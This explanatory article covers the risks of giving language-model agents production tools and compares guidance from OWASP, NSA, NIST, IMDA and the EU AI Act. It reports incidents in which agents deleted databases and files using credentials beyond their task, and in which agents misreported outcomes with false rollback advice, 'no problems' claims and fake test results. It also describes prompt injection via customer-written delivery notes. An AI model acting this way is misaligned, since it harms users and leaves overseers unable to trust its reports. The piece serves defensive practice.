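# Questions to answer before connecting a language model to production tools: attribution, preview, cancellation, recovery and tool output

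## Connecting a model to production tools, and the questions to ask first

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it can explain how to refund a customer but cannot issue the refund. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual result, in which the model suggests a list of steps and a person carries them out one at a time, while the model guesses at whatever it cannot see.

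Tools take the person out of that step. A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model, such as querying a database, sending an email or deleting a file. A model that keeps using tools until it finishes a task is commonly called an agent. When its tools act on a business's production systems, a mistake in the model's output can cause a mistaken payment or a lost record. The team connecting the model therefore has some questions to settle first, most of which are easier to answer before the first real call.

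### How a model acts

To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names one operation and gives its arguments. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request, so the model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, and the model determines when and how to call them.

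Take an invented online shop with a customer-support assistant. A customer writes that the lamp in order 1182 arrived broken.

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model answers with a tool call: look up order 1182.
3. The harness checks the call and runs it with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the order system accepts.
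4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model emits another call, perhaps a refund of 50 dollars, and the harness repeats steps 3 and 4. When the model writes a message with no tool call in it, the loop ends.

Whoever builds and sets up the harness decides how much checking happens in step 3. The harness may ask the user to approve a call before running it, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains, or it may run every call it receives. The team's own harness has no control over a few tools. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the call has usually finished by the time the team's program receives it.

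The model receives a tool's description and output, but never the code behind it. If the refund system returns "done" without having paid anyone, the model has only that output to go on. The model also generates the closing message to the user ("I have refunded your order"), and no step in the basic loop checks that message against the shop's accounts.

An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one request before it returns control to the user, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's description of OpenAI's coding agent.

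### Plugins, configurations and production systems

Developers can write their own tools, but many now install tools written by others. They commonly connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An application requests a list of tools from an MCP server, then sends it calls. When the project released the current version on 28 July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

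A plugin is a package or server that offers tools to a model. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a package can hold an MCP server, "skills" (written instructions for a particular kind of work), or both, as well as commands that run at fixed points in the agent's operation. Installing a plugin can therefore change the model's instructions as well as its abilities. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced support for a shared format that lets one package serve several applications.

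A remote plugin can change after it is installed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows the list of tools to change over time, and OpenAI lists it as an advantage that the operator of an MCP server can update the server's behaviour independently. A team may therefore be calling different code from the code it reviewed a month earlier.

The configuration is everything set up around the model that shapes its actions: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool list, the permissions, the settings and the versions of each part. Some platforms store much of this as a single numbered object. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes a bundle of model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills whose version number starts at 1 and rises with every change. The number only partly identifies what ran, because a developer can override the model, the prompt or the tools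 for one session without creating a new version, and a remote server can change its behaviour while its entry in the bundle stays the same. The defaults are also worth checking, since the built-in tools in Anthropic's example use the permission policy `always_allow` unless the developer sets another.

A production system is a live system on which real users, data or money depend. The glossary entry *Production* from VITA, the state of Virginia's IT agency, defines the production environment as the live one that users access, as opposed to the copies developers use for building and testing. Whether an agent is connected to production depends on which systems its credentials let it access. An assistant labelled "test" on a developer's laptop is connected to production if it holds a key to the real customer database.

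### The support assistant and its four tools

The shop's assistant has four tools.

| Tool | Effect |
|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Reads an order, with the customer's name, address and delivery notes; changes nothing |
| `issue_refund` | Sends money from the shop's account to the customer's card |
| `email_customer` | Sends a message that the shop cannot call back |
| `close_account` | Ends the customer's access and cancels any open orders |

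They correspond to four kinds of consequence: accessing private information, spending money, sending or publishing something, and deleting something. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses these four to describe agents' actions to people without a software background.

MCP has a more technical vocabulary for the same purpose. A server can attach four hints to a tool, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained in a March post. The hints cover whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server gives no hints, the default is the riskier answer to each. The order look-up is read-only. Closing an account is destructive, though closing it twice does no more harm than closing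 it once. The refund is harder to classify, because the protocol contrasts "destructive" changes with "additive" ones, and a refund adds an entry to the ledger but also takes 50 dollars out of the bank. Hints can also be false. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it, so the maintainers advise developers to base their safety guarantees on something other than hints.

Suppose a fault at the warehouse has delayed 40 orders. The support manager tells the assistant to refund each customer 50 dollars, email each of them an apology, and close three other accounts whose holders have asked to leave. The refunds total 2,000 dollars. The job needs at least 123 tool calls: 40 look-ups, 40 refunds, 40 emails and three closures. At two seconds a call, the assistant finishes in about four minutes. An employee who spent two minutes on each refund would need 80 minutes for the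 refunds alone.

### Why ordinary software controls do not settle the matter

For decades, companies have protected live systems from faulty programs by reviewing code, testing it on a copy of the system, limiting what each account can do, and keeping logs and backups. All of this is still worth doing when the caller is a model, but several of these controls rest on assumptions that are no longer true.

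Code review works best when the actions are written down beforehand. In a conventional refund script, a reviewer can read the line that selects the orders and the line that issues the refunds. For the assistant, a reviewer can read the tool list and the system prompt, but the sequence of calls is determined only during the conversation, and may change if a customer words the same complaint differently. Tests can cover only a sample of the possible sequences. Even the tool list is not fully reliable because, as Yan points out, no central authority verifies that the names and descriptions of MCP tools fully describe their effects.

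In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab writes that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. A coding agent had already deleted the production database of Railway's customer PocketOS in a single call. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the case in *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

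Access control can limit which operations a credential permits and cap the amounts, but it cannot distinguish a deserved refund from an undeserved one, because both are the same call with the same credential. Reviewed code or an employee used to make that judgement, and now the model makes it. Access control also tends to be looser in practice than on paper. Zhong and colleagues note that agents on a person's machine operate with that person's privileges. If the shop lends the assistant a supervisor's login for convenience, every system behind that login will treat the assistant's calls as the supervisor's.

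Writing "always confirm before closing an account" into the system prompt may not supply the missing limits, because a natural-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary, as Yan cautions. The model may well follow the instruction nearly every time, but no mechanism stops the call when it doesn't. Filters that look for dangerous commands can stop a call, but Zhong and colleagues explain that they match the text of a command. Many different commands can have the same effect, and one command can have different effects in different settings.

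The assistant also reads text written by strangers, and a support assistant does this for most of its work. Database programmers dealt with a related danger by sending commands and data separately, so that the database would not run a customer's name as a command. Models have no equivalent separation. Bolin describes how each item in the agent's initial prompt has a role, such as "system" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give it. These roles make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, but it can still do so. The MCP maintainers say that models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's.

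Human support staff also decide what to do in the moment, read strangers' messages and hold a login. Shops manage that risk with refund limits and supervisors, and much of that practice carries over to an assistant. The differences are in speed and in what happens after an error. A supervisor who checks the refund queue once an hour would catch a human employee partway through the 40 refunds, but would catch the assistant long after the last one. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

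### The six questions

1. Who and what caused this action? Suppose one of the 40 refunds goes to the wrong customer, and the payment record shows only an amount, a time and the login "support". To repair the fault the shop needs the principal (the person or service on whose authority the assistant acted), and also the model, the plugin and the configuration. The manager may have pasted in a wrong order number, or a plugin update may have changed how the tool reads one, and the two call for different repairs.

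2. Can someone see it beforehand? A preview displays what an action will change before it runs, and an approval is a decision, by a person or an automated reviewer, to let it run. The quality of the second depends on the first. A box that reads "refund order 1182, 50 dollars" repeats the arguments of the call. It does not tell the manager that a colleague refunded the same order yesterday.

3. Can someone stop it? If the manager presses "stop" after 12 refunds, 600 dollars has already left the account. The button may keep the other 28 from starting. Whether it halts a thirteenth that the harness has already sent is up to the payment system, and a button that only stops the model from writing would not affect it.

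4. Can the shop reverse it? Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was. A closed account may allow this if the shop uses soft delete, which hides data at once and destroys it only after a waiting period, though the cancelled orders are another matter. Taking back a mistaken refund means charging the customer again. That is compensation, a further action that makes up for the first without erasing it. For the email there is only a second email.

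5. What if a tool's answer is incomplete? The order system might return the first 25 delayed orders and leave the rest for a second page. If the model takes the page for the whole list, 15 customers go without their 750 dollars and the closing message still reports success. A worse case is a refund call that times out. The money may or may not have moved, which makes this an unknown outcome, and a retry may pay the customer twice. An idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request so that the payment system recognises a repeat, prevents the double payment if that system supports it.

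6. What if the answer is hostile? A customer can type into the delivery notes that the manager has approved a full refund on every order, or that the assistant should email them the other customers' addresses. `look_up_order` returns those words along with the rest of the order. This is prompt injection: text in material a model reads, written to make the model follow someone else's instructions.

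The last question shows why a team cannot approve tools one at a time. The MCP maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, anyone who controls part of what it reads can use it to steal data. In the shop, `look_up_order` supplies the first two and `email_customer` the third. Restricting the email tool to existing customers' addresses would keep outsiders from receiving anything, but it would not exclude the person who wrote the delivery note, who is an existing customer.

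## What published guidance asks for

OpenAI published early guidance in December 2023, when GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. In its example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted agreed practices for judging who had fallen short.

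*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* advises that a user approve any decision too important to get wrong, such as a large irreversible payment, and have enough context to understand what it implies. It suggests giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that can be traced to the person responsible. The identifier could be optional in general, but a tool provider could require it before a high-stakes transaction. The paper also recommends that users be able to shut an agent down gracefully at any time, or block one kind of action, for example by revoking its financial credentials. Because stopping an agent midway can cause other problems, an agent that has invited two of five people to a meeting should already have prepared a script to warn those two.

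The paper also recommends a ledger of the agent's actions, provided that actions a person reviews only afterwards are easier to reverse than those that need approval beforehand.

None of the seven practices covers attackers who hijack an agent, though the paper says such attacks will probably be a significant challenge. It also lists more than 30 open questions, including how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp" and how to test that an agent obeys the limits set for it.

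Later guidance keeps most of this outline and also addresses attackers. OpenAI's own practice has become more concrete too. According to AI Productivity's *How OpenAI Runs Codex Safely Inside Its Own Engineering Org*, the company said in May 2026 that each task it gives its coding agent, Codex, internally runs in an isolated container that cannot reach production systems, and that consequential actions such as merging code go through an approval workflow.

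### The newer documents and their force

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 in December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, which is voluntary guidance for builders, defenders and decision-makers. OWASP organises it by risk, so a team starts with what could go wrong and works back to its own controls.

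The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the broadest of the newer documents. Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain wrote it as advice for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate parts for those who develop, sell and operate agents. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, the online shop should probably not have connected `issue_refund`, and even `look_up_order` is doubtful because it returns customers' addresses.

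The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations that use the protocol in production or other high-stakes settings. The agency's main complaint is that MCP leaves security to whoever implements it. Authorisation is optional, the protocol does not define how to link a session to an identity, and many implementations log little or nothing.

The November 2025 version of the MCP specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason, so an application that never asks for human confirmation can still conform. The NSA quotes the project's admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

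The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project and ask the public questions such as how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and still invites more, on a page now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The centre plans a practice guide based on working examples from its laboratories, but the project does not yet have any requirements for teams to comply with.

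Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the most practical of the group. It is voluntary guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. The current version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from several. IMDA prefers limits that work the same way every time. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the call with an access control instead of forbidding it in the prompt. An access control also helps with testing, since anyone can attempt the blocked call and see whether it fails.

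Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, requires Microsoft's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The rule about failing would be fairly easy to test. A tester could cap refunds at 50 dollars, request an 80-dollar refund, and see whether the model stops or issues two smaller refunds.

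### The one law among them

Only the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties here, and its logging and human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness. The shop's assistant would probably not be classed as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically over its lifetime, and the companies that supply and use it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret, override or reverse its output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

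These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

An inspector can easily check some of the requirements, for example by pressing a stop button or asking for a log from five months ago. The requirements for what a log must contain are vaguer. Article 12 names the purposes that logs must serve, but lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

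### The six questions compared

| Document | Attribution | Preview | Cancel | Reversal | Incomplete output | Malicious output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Identifier leading to a responsible person; ledger of actions | Approval with enough context; how to provide it left open | Graceful shutdown at any time, including sub-agents | Easier reversal for actions reviewed only afterwards | Fallback for crashes and outages | No practice against hijacking |
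| Australian Signals Directorate | Cryptographic identity for each agent; readable tool logs | Approval before high-impact actions; nothing on what the approver sees | Interruption during a task | Reversibility after a task; rollback of the agent | Stop and escalate when uncertain | Validate tool responses; filter for injected instructions |
| NSA | Parameters and identities for every call | Criticises weak approvals; no matching recommendation | Nothing | Nothing | Warns that MCP does not enforce safe repetition | Treat every output as untrusted; inspect before passing on |
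| Booth and colleagues | Asks how to tie actions to a person's authorisation | Asks how an agent might convey its intent | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Asks what prevents injection and limits the damage |
| IMDA | Unique identity tied to a supervising agent, person or department | Short request that makes the risk clear | A way to take agents offline | Approval before irreversible actions | Alerts on repeated failed calls | List of trusted servers; tracing of untrusted data |
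| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | Overseers able to interpret output | Stop button or similar | Power to override or reverse output | Resilience to errors and faults | Resilience to manipulated inputs |

Every row includes attribution, though mostly as the identity of the agent and the person behind it. The NSA comes closest to asking for a full record. It recommends logging the exact parameters of every tool and model call and keeping a separate inventory of deployed agents and tools with their versions. It does not ask for each record to include the system prompt version or the settings. From those logs, the shop could see who received a mistaken refund and through which tool, but might not learn that someone had edited the prompt an hour earlier.

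An audit log can also be misleading when it records the correct identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent's privileges to approve payments, and the audit log records the approvals as normal activity by a trusted agent.

Recommendations for approval are nearly as common as those for attribution. The six agencies add that designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and never leave that decision to the agent. There is much less guidance on what the approver should see. IMDA gives the most, advising short requests without long logs or raw data, and the option to edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. One of its case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent,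 which shows a plain-language explanation alongside a complex command. For a database backup, the explanation states where the copy will go and that the original will stay unchanged. This is more helpful than the command alone, but it describes what the command should do, and a wrong explanation could lead someone to approve a harmful command.

On cancellation, most of the documents recommend some means of stopping the agent. Shavit and colleagues discuss half-finished work in the most detail, using the example of the meeting invitations and their prepared script. The six agencies ask for "interruption during task execution" but do not discuss a payment the harness has already sent.

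The agencies want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, but their specific advice on rollback is about returning the agent to known-good behaviour. That does not undo actions the agent has already taken. For example, restoring last month's version of the assistant would not recover 2,000 dollars in refunds it had issued.

IMDA treats reversibility as a factor in deciding how much freedom to give an agent, and cites Dayos, a Singapore automation company, as an example. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It classes about 60% of requests, including password resets and access requests, as fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does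 not handle the remaining 10%, such as production deployments. The scheme is clear and easy to copy, but "fully reversible" seems generous for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, revoking it at the next audit does not undo what that person has already read.

Published guidance covers incomplete tool output least of these questions. Several documents recommend general resilience, and the six agencies advise that an agent stop and escalate to a person when it is uncertain. This advice would not help when the shop's order system returns only the first page of a list, because a model that treats that page as the whole list has no reason to be uncertain.

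The NSA briefly addresses the related problem of a call that times out. It notes that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating a request is harmless, and that implementers may overlook this. It recommends adding expiry times and other data that let a server reject delayed or duplicated messages. This would catch a second copy of the same message, but if the model responds to a timeout by writing a new refund request, the server receives a valid new message and may pay the refund again.

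Malicious tool output was missing from published guidance in 2023 but is a standard item in 2026. The NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the team has vetted the tool, and checking it for length, forbidden keywords and hidden instructions before anything else uses it. The agency says the products for this are immature. The six agencies likewise say that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. A delivery note claiming that the manager has approved a refund is short and contains no suspicious word, so a simple filter would probably let it through.

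### Ticking the list without testing anything

A company could answer "yes" to most of these recommendations without running its agent. The shop has a log, an approval box, a stop button and a filter for hostile text, but it may never have checked whether the manager reads the approval requests or whether the stop button halts queued refunds.

Shavit and colleagues would accept part of this, since they call their practices insufficient on their own. They proposed them partly to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. If everyone agrees that a deployer should require approval for large payments, a deployer that skipped this step can less easily blame the user. Even an untested list of practices can help settle responsibility in this way, but that does little for a customer whose money has gone to someone else.

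The six agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production, hiring or assigning people to attack them, and regularly assessing whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval. They acknowledge that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They therefore advise starting with low-risk tasks and assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly.

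IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change a proposed action and how long they take, since few rejections or very quick decisions may indicate rubber-stamping. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a manager rejects two refunds out of 1,000, the manager may be careless, or the assistant may have been right 998 times. To find out which, the shop would have to include some refunds it knows are wrong and check whether the manager rejects them.

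These are reasonable replies, but not all of them define what counts as passing a test. The agencies want agents to have no write access to their logs, and the shop can check this in a minute by having the assistant try to change one. The agencies also want the shop to validate tool responses. To test this, the shop must first decide which hostile notes to try, how many to try, and how many failures to accept, and the agencies suggest no figures.

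## Incident reports: what happened when agents damaged real systems

Some teams didn't learn which of their controls worked until an agent damaged a live system. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It is a good first case because its founder and its hosting company both published accounts that readers can compare.

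### The PocketOS deletion

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew whether anyone could recover the data. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's post and Railway's agree on the main steps.

1. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
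2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a customer's data.
3. To do that it needed a token that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
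4. The token also worked for everything else in the account. The agent used it to send a single request, `volumeDelete`, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.
5. The API deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The production database was on it, and so were the volume's backups. By Crane's count this took nine seconds.

PocketOS couldn't access a recent copy of its data, so it restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

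### What Railway recovered and what it changed

Railway recovered the missing three months of data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of Monday 27 April announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the customer has everything back. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and emergency work, which is serious for a small business but much less than the loss Crane first described.

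The two sides still disagree about several details, including how narrowly customers could restrict a token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", with full power over the account, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the steps for creating one did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Both may be right, because those limits restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to restrict what it could do. A token confined to staging would have protected the production database, but a token for managing production domains might not have if it could also delete production volumes.

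Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway separately keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. He does not specify which copy the engineers restored. PocketOS's data was recoverable all along, but for more than 30 hours nobody could tell the company so. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokesperson attributes the delay to a support engineer who believed that someone was already working on the ticket.

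Railway's dashboard already used soft delete, so a person who removed a volume there had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the same 48-hour delay for the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. This would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. A customer who takes three days to notice would still lose the volume, so Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is too strong.

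The request also contained very little information about who sent it. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated it exactly as it would a command from a person or an automated deployment. The token led back to Crane's account, but only other evidence showed that an agent had used it.

Much of the press coverage dwelt on what Crane calls the agent's "confession". When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause and no substitute for a log, because the model generated the explanation afterwards, in response to his question. Chandler reports that the agent ignored instructions against destructive commands, but the rule quoted in the list was narrower. It forbids destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the version-control program Git, and so doesn't cover a deletion request to a hosting company. Crane concludes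 that system prompts are advisory and that the API and the tokens have to enforce the limits.

### Four shorter cases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent told him that a rollback could not bring the data back, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Whether a change is reversible depends on the database and its backups, so a team should find out by testing a restore rather than relying on the agent's answer.

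**DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs data engineering courses. He describes the incident, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. Claude had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

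The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told the agent to delete only these duplicates, and meanwhile copied an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that described the real course platform. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy` as cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run.

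The command removed the database, the network and the load balancers, along with the automatic backups of 2.5 years of coursework. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Upgrading his support plan to get a fast reply added about 10% to his cloud bill.

The trouble began with incomplete tool output. Terraform's plan was correct for the state file it had, and the agent carried it out until Grigorev asked why there were so many new resources. Cancelling stopped the remaining work but left the half-built duplicates in place, and the attempt to remove them destroyed the platform. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the review of Terraform's plans, which he calls the last safety layer. According to his post, he has since withdrawn the agent's permission to run commands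 or write files, and he now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. This contradicts Chandler, who writes that none of Grigorev's new precautions involved changes to the agent. Grigorev also built a nightly job that restores the latest backup and checks that the database answers a query.

**48,000 files, September 2026.** The evidence for this case is weaker because it comes from one developer's Reddit post that is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, has more detail. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows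 folders that were really pointers to the live files.

According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written its own clean-up script, which did not recognise the pointers, so it followed them and deleted what it found. The agent was supposed to remove about 7,300 of the deleted files. The script also destroyed the stored contents of the local Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

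A preview would have helped only if it listed the files the command would delete. The command itself appeared to remove a test folder, which is what the developer wanted. A stop button would have helped only a little, because the command deleted roughly 470 files a second. A developer who pressed the button after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 files.

On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company had supposedly given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the report the same day and noted that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an AI. The story spread in English the next day through *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV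 Show* (Gil, 2026), which reported that the premiere had moved from 22 November to 2027.

TV4 then investigated. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that the broadcaster had found no AI involvement and had concluded that a person deleted the show and a backup failed. The raw footage survives, so the editors can cut the season again. TV4's conclusion is better evidence than an anonymous tip, though the report doesn't explain how TV4 reached it. The case shows how hard attribution becomes after the event. If the server had recorded which account and program issued the deletion, TV4 could have answered *Aftonbladet* on the first day.

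Even when everyone agrees that an agent was responsible, it may be unclear which model was running. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an August 2026 case in which Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to Opus 4.8 before the directory was deleted. The switch may have contributed to the accident. A log that recorded only the model the developer had chosen would be wrong about which model was running at the time of the deletion.

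| Case | Reported outcome | Question nobody had settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Data recovered after about three days | Reversal: what copies exist, and who can restore them? Also preview: the API asked for no confirmation |
| Replit | Data restored by rollback | Reversal: does rollback work, according to something other than the agent? |
| DataTalks.Club | Data restored after 24 hours | Incomplete output: is the state file there? Also cancellation: what does a cancelled command leave behind? |
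| 48,000 files | Live files and local version history deleted | Preview: which files will the script reach? |
| Television edit | Season re-edited, premiere moved to 2027 | Attribution: who or what deleted it? |

No attacker appears in any of these cases, so they provide no evidence about malicious tool output. A larger collection of reports includes some attacks.

### A study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, as groundwork for YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026, ending just before the PocketOS deletion. Most (205) are GitHub issues, where users report software faults. The rest are from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers removed duplicates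 and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated how an attack could work, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first read 100 reports by hand to develop the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which provided a check against the first 100 and a first draft for the rest. The researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions as they did so. This method is sensible for so many reports, but a model drafted many of the labels from people's complaints, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

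The figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out the reports in which the answer was unknown.

| Aspect | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or otherwise wrote to files 44%; deleted 39%; leaked secrets 17% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%; recognised the harm and apologised 21%; gave a false account 11% |
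| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%; later 10%; still unaware 8% |
| Whether the user could recover | Unrecoverable 40%; recoverable with substantial effort 29%; easily recoverable 31% |

The unrecoverable cases divide into total loss (23%), such as personal files without a backup, and partial loss (17%), such as work the user had not yet saved to version control. Leaked passwords are unrecoverable in a different sense, because the disclosure can't be undone.

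The row on agents' reactions matters most to a team that relies on the agent's closing message. In more than two-thirds of the known cases, the agent gave no sign that anything was wrong. One reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. Zhong and colleagues describe the 11% as lying, although it is hard to establish intent from a report, even when the agent's statement was false. Their examples include fake test results and invented recovery steps, similar to the false rollback advice that Lemkin received.

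The researchers analyzed the causes of all 290 reports, and each report could have several. They found a model failure in 168, a harness failure in 218 and a problem with user review in 105.

The model's failures were often simple. One agent deleted files it had been asked to archive. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the instruction was lost when the harness condensed a long conversation, which a better model alone would not fix. Prompt injection accounted for 21 reports, with the hostile text in places such as project files, web pages and GitHub issues.

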